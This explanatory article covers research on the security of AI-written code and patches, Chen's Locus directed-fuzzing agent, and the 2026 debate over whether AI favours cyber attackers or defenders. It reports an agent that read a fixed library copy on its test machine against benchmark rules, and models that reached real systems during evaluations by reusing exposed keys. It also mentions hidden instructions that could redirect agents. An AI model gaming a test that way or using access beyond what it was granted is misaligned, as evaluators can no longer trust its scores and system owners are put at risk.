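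Much of the decline was in correctness. On expansion tasks, the share of Claude's programs that worked fell from 64.6 to 45.5 percent. The share of those working programs that were secure also fell, from about 80 to 68 percent.

To check whether longer prompts could explain the decline, Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two requests with unrelated ones. OpenAI's o4-mini then scored 58 percent on the SecCodePLT tasks, about the same as its 56.8 percent for single requests, but only 38.7 percent on expansion. The difficulty seems to come from revising earlier work as the goal changes. Security advice again had a limited effect. Adding it to the last request raised o4-mini's score on the full set of expansion tasks from 30.6 to 35.5 percent, still far below the 49.4 percent the model scored on single requests without advice.

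Many coding tools ask a model only for the lines to change instead of a complete new program. Asking for only the changed lines made the results worse for all six models tested. On the SecCodePLT editing tasks, o4-mini's score fell from 48.1 to 37.7 percent, and the share of its programs that worked but were insecure rose from 14.5 to 19.2 percent.

Agents lost their advantage over models alone when single requests became conversations. GPT-5 with an agent called Aider scored 53.0 percent on single requests, slightly more than GPT-5 alone, but over the conversations it averaged 35.8 percent and GPT-5 alone averaged 39.7 percent. The agents confused files and misused their tools, and these errors accumulated from one turn to the next. Agents may do better in normal use, because the experiment approved every action automatically, while many agents would ask the programmer when unsure.

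Chen's NSF CAREER award, worth about $573,000 over five years, paid for part of this work. According to the University of Maryland's *Chen Receives NSF CAREER Award to Improve Security of AI Coding Tools* (2025), the project aims to build benchmarks and measures for tasks from basic exercises to complex projects, develop methods for generating code that is both secure and high quality, and teach models safe practices without limiting their other abilities. In her 2026 lecture, Chen names two possible approaches to more secure assistants. One is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for good results, and the other is to have models write code and unit tests together. She also treats the repair of flaws as a form of code generation.

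### What a passing score can hide

When a benchmark is made from real security flaws, the fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Invented exercises have this problem to a lesser degree. Dilgren and colleagues found that models sometimes reproduced the developers' code word for word, so the researchers renamed one variable in each function. A memorized answer would then use a name that no longer existed and would not compile. The exact copying stopped, but a model could still remember what the fix did and write it again with the new name.

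In a June 2026 audit of its leaderboard, Endor Labs found that agents' memory of known repairs was distorting the scores. Some agents also found the repairs on the test machine. The instructions prohibited them from looking for an existing repair in the project's history or on the web, but in one task involving Mako, a Python library, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 found a corrected copy of the library among the installed files and read the function it was supposed to write. Endor Labs also found unreliable tests, which can make a score too high or too low.

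Even an honest pass proves little about security in general. Each SecRepoBench task has exactly one security test, the input that crashed the original program. Dilgren and colleagues assume that this input will also expose the flaw in code that a model writes differently, but different code may fail on a different input or contain another kind of flaw. For example, if the condition in Chen's array function were corrected to "index >= size", the function would pass a test that enters 3. It would still read memory outside the array if a user entered −1, because it never checks for negative numbers.

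## AI agents, software repair and the balance between attack and defense

An AI system that can find software flaws helps developers repair them, but it also helps criminals exploit them. Security researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for the question of which side gains more from a new capability, and how soon.

The balance between attack and defense depends on four kinds of work. Both sides look for flaws. Attackers then write an exploit, which is an input or program that uses a flaw to do harm, such as stealing data or taking over a machine. Developers write a repair, called a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

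Attackers can gain even when AI speeds up both sides. Suppose an attacker and a developer learn of a flaw on the same day. The developer needs 10 days to write a patch, a hospital needs another 30 to install it, and the attacker needs 45 to build an exploit. The hospital is protected 5 days before the exploit is ready. Now suppose AI cuts the time to write the patch to 1 day and the time to build the exploit to 5, while the hospital still needs 30 days to install the patch. The attacker now has 26 days to strike before the hospital is protected.

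### Chen's statements on AI and defense

Chen's statements are mostly about what AI could do for defense, and she does not appear to have said publicly whether she expects it to help attackers or defenders more. In September 2023, she said that there would always be new security threats and that fighting them would take new knowledge, dedication and the latest tools, including AI, according to the Maryland Cybersecurity Center's *AI Security Expert Yizheng Chen Joins MC2* (2023). She wanted humans and AI to work together on security problems, and also wanted to protect users from flaws in AI products.

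By November 2024, Chen expected AI-generated security solutions to become standard, according to UMIACS's *Evaluating the Use of LLM Agents to Provide Better Software Security* (2024). But she said people must first have good reason to believe that the fixes are efficient, effective and trustworthy.

In her May 2026 lecture, Chen described patching as a code generation problem. A model that repairs a program produces a "diff", a list of lines to remove and add. Her work on secure code is therefore relevant to repair, and so is a weakness found in the multi-turn study, where models did worse when they had to supply only the changed lines.

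Her slides also stress how slowly people repair software. About 30 percent of the flaws in SecRepoBench took developers more than 8 days to fix, and about 10 percent took more than 100 days. In 2021, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix flaws reported by Project Zero, a Google security team. Writing the code may account for only part of that time, because developers also have to notice a report, understand it, and test and release the patch. A model that writes patches in minutes would not shorten the wait to minutes. These figures exclude the time users take to install a patch.

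In her lecture, Chen emphasizes how slow repair is, which suggests she thinks AI could help defenders a great deal there. This is an inference, and even if it is correct, attackers could still gain more from AI overall.

The 2024 article also announced a two-year project that Chen leads, with $1.7 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The project is to develop LLM agents that would find a flaw, analyze it properly, and write a patch that leaves the software secure and working, along with benchmarks difficult enough to test them. This is a much broader task than judging whether a single function is vulnerable.

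Chen planned to build the benchmarks from some of the most challenging known flaws, so that human solutions could serve as the correct answers. She also wanted problems that the models had not trained on, because an agent could otherwise pass by reproducing a fix from its training data. Both aims are hard to meet for long, because each new generation of models trains on more recent data.

### Locus and directed fuzzing

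Before developers repair a suspected flaw, they need to know that it is real. Ordinary fuzzing looks for any input that makes a program fail. Directed fuzzing looks for an input that triggers a specific suspected flaw, such as an array index going out of bounds on a certain line. If it finds one, the developer knows that the flaw is real and can use the input to test the patch.

In *Locus* (2025), Zhu, Yu and four colleagues, including Chen, used an LLM agent to speed up this search. Their method adds checks to the program that stop a run early when it can no longer reach the suspected flaw, so the fuzzer can try more inputs in the same time.

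One of their examples is an old flaw in libpng, a library that reads PNG images. A PNG file consists of chunks, many of them optional, and this flaw can occur only if the file has a chunk containing a color palette. Many directed fuzzers favor inputs that bring the program closer to the target, measured in steps through its code. In libpng, the branches that handle the different chunks are all equally far from the flaw, so the distance gives no indication that the palette matters.

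The agent searched the code and proposed a check just before the vulnerable function, to stop the run if the file had no palette. This was correct but almost useless, because libpng already made a similar check at that point. The agent then moved its check earlier, to just after the program had read the chunks. Finally, it moved the check into the branch that reads the image data, because the PNG standard requires any palette to come before that data. With this three-line change, a fuzzer called AFLGo triggered the flaw in an average of 2.5 hours instead of 20.

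A wrong check could throw away the very inputs that the fuzzer is looking for. Zhu and colleagues therefore require every check to satisfy this condition:

ψ(s) = True ⟹ φ(s) = True

Here s is a state of the program, ψ is true when the program has reached the flaw, and φ is the agent's check. Any run that reaches the flaw must also pass the check. To test this, the system uses symbolic execution, which follows paths through a program with symbols in place of specific values. It searches for a path that reaches the flaw but fails the check. If it finds one, the agent has to try again. The search can miss such a path, especially in code with loops, so it is not a proof.

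The agent's relocated checks needed validation. In an experiment on five flaws with AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, the checks slowed the search for four of them when the team skipped validation. With validation, the search was faster for all five. The agent used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, and its mistakes did little harm because other software could catch them.

The team tested Locus with eight fuzzers on 28 known flaws and reported an average speedup of 41.6 times. A few extreme cases account for most of that average. For the fuzzer SelectFuzz, the average speedup was 214 times, but the median, calculated from the paper's results for individual flaws, was about 3. For AFL++, the average was 15 and the median about 2.

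The speedups also leave out Locus's preparation time, which ranged from about 8 to 23 minutes per program. With Locus, AFL++ found one flaw in an audio library in 19 seconds instead of 451, but preparation for that library took an average of 498 seconds. The benefit is clearer for flaws that take hours to reach, and using the model cost only $0.72 per flaw on average.

The team also ran 42 day-long searches on software that others had already fuzzed heavily, including the media player VLC. They found seven previously unknown bugs, although the figure in the paper's abstract is eight. AFL++ found all seven within a day with Locus and only two without it. This comparison favors Locus because it includes only bugs that Locus had helped to find.

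Attackers could use the same method. Zhu and colleagues list generating exploits among the uses of directed fuzzing, along with debugging and confirming reported bugs. They also gave Locus 28 published patches and asked it to write the condition that triggers each flaw. In 27 cases the condition matched the one human experts had written, and in the remaining case it was more precise. An attacker could plausibly use Locus to learn from a new patch how to attack people who have not yet installed it, although turning an input that crashes a program into a working exploit takes further work.

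### The security of the agents themselves

An agent that repairs software needs access to files, tools and often the internet, and an attacker who gains control of it gets that access too. Chen ended her 2026 lecture with open questions, including what permissions an agent should have, whether instructions hidden in the material it reads could redirect it, and whether it might leak private data or load a malicious plugin. A team including Chen found that agents that browse the web for a user are more likely than a language model alone to carry out harmful requests, according to the Maryland Cybersecurity Center's *UMIACS Researchers Investigate Security Threats to Web AI Agents*.

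Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders, says UK official* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Such incidents make it harder to meet Chen's condition that people must have good reason to trust AI-generated fixes.

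### Attack and defense in 2026

AI agents were already finding real flaws before 2026, but in small numbers. In 2024, an agent in a contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, found and patched a flaw in the SQLite database, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Chen's slides cite the same team's work as a sign of progress in repair, noting that the models' patches were fairly close to good ones. In summer 2025, Google said its Big Sleep agent had found roughly 20 "zero-days", flaws unknown to the software's makers.

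AI then quickly began finding flaws on a larger scale. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), developers said that AI had gone from reporting nonexistent flaws to finding real ones within a few months. United States Cybersecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks used AI to find 75 flaws in its own products in one month.

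Finding so many flaws helps defenders only if they can repair them. In March, security experts Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. This supports Chen's emphasis on repair. But by September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, according to Martin.

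Attackers have the same kinds of tools. United States Cybersecurity Magazine reported that Google discovered a zero-day exploit that it believes was the first developed with AI. Companies can restrict access to their strongest models, but that may give defenders only a short lead. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in June the security company Graphistry called GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the first open-weight model it would recommend for security work close to the frontier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safety controls.

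A patch protects users only after they install it, and they may have less and less time to do so. In a 2026 report, the security experts Robert Lee, Gadi Evron and Rich Mogull wrote that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks was shrinking toward zero, according to Kelley Damore of SC Media UK.

Even so, predictions of a wave of new attacks had not come true by the autumn. Research released around August's Black Hat security conference found that AI was making familiar attacks faster and more numerous but not replacing them, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). In September, Martin wrote that no one had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. But successful intrusions can go unnoticed for a long time, so this is weak evidence that defenders are ahead.

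### Why attackers may be able to use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that AI currently favors attackers. Martin reports two main reasons. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or does not, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work often has no clear point of success that the system can detect.

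Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. If an attack fails, the attacker can usually try again. A defender acts on the live systems that a company depends on, and a bad patch or firewall rule can shut them down as thoroughly as an attack would. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defender down. The reporter Derek Johnson noted in August that criminals tend not to care about collateral damage from their agents.

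Chismon suggested that defenders start by using AI for low-risk tasks, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts, and judge other uses partly by how predictable and reversible they are. His agency is building Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. But he called safe autonomous defense an unsolved problem and warned organizations not to wait for it.

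### The case for defenders

People who expect defenders to gain can accept most of Chismon's argument, because it applies mainly to live systems. Developers can look for flaws and test patches on a separate copy of the software, where a mistake does little damage. Security and unit tests like those in SecRepoBench can also show fairly clearly whether they have succeeded. Such tests can miss flaws, but they let an agent make many attempts without a person approving each one.

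Developers also have the advantage of being able to search their code before anyone else has it. If they repair a flaw before release, no hospital or website has to install a patch for it. As models improve, more new software could reach users with few flaws that an attacker's model can find.

CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that AI could help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can put delays and obstacles in an attacker's way. This depends on AI reliably doing the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and on defenders keeping up with the faster discovery of flaws. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* adds that AI is good at recognizing patterns in large amounts of data. Large organizations and security companies have more data on intrusions than attackers do, and can use it to train better detectors.

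Even on this view, a dangerous period may come first. The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects attackers to benefit while defenders are slow to adopt AI, partly because many organizations focus on complying with rules. Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, who co-wrote an expert report on the subject, also thinks attackers are ahead for now, but that investment in AI-supported defense could change this, according to ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026).

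How long that period lasts will depend heavily on software already in use, since checking new code before release doesn't protect a hospital running an old system. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that AI-based defense lagged most in repairing flaws and deploying defenses. The experts in their study expected attackers to keep the advantage, but by a shrinking margin.
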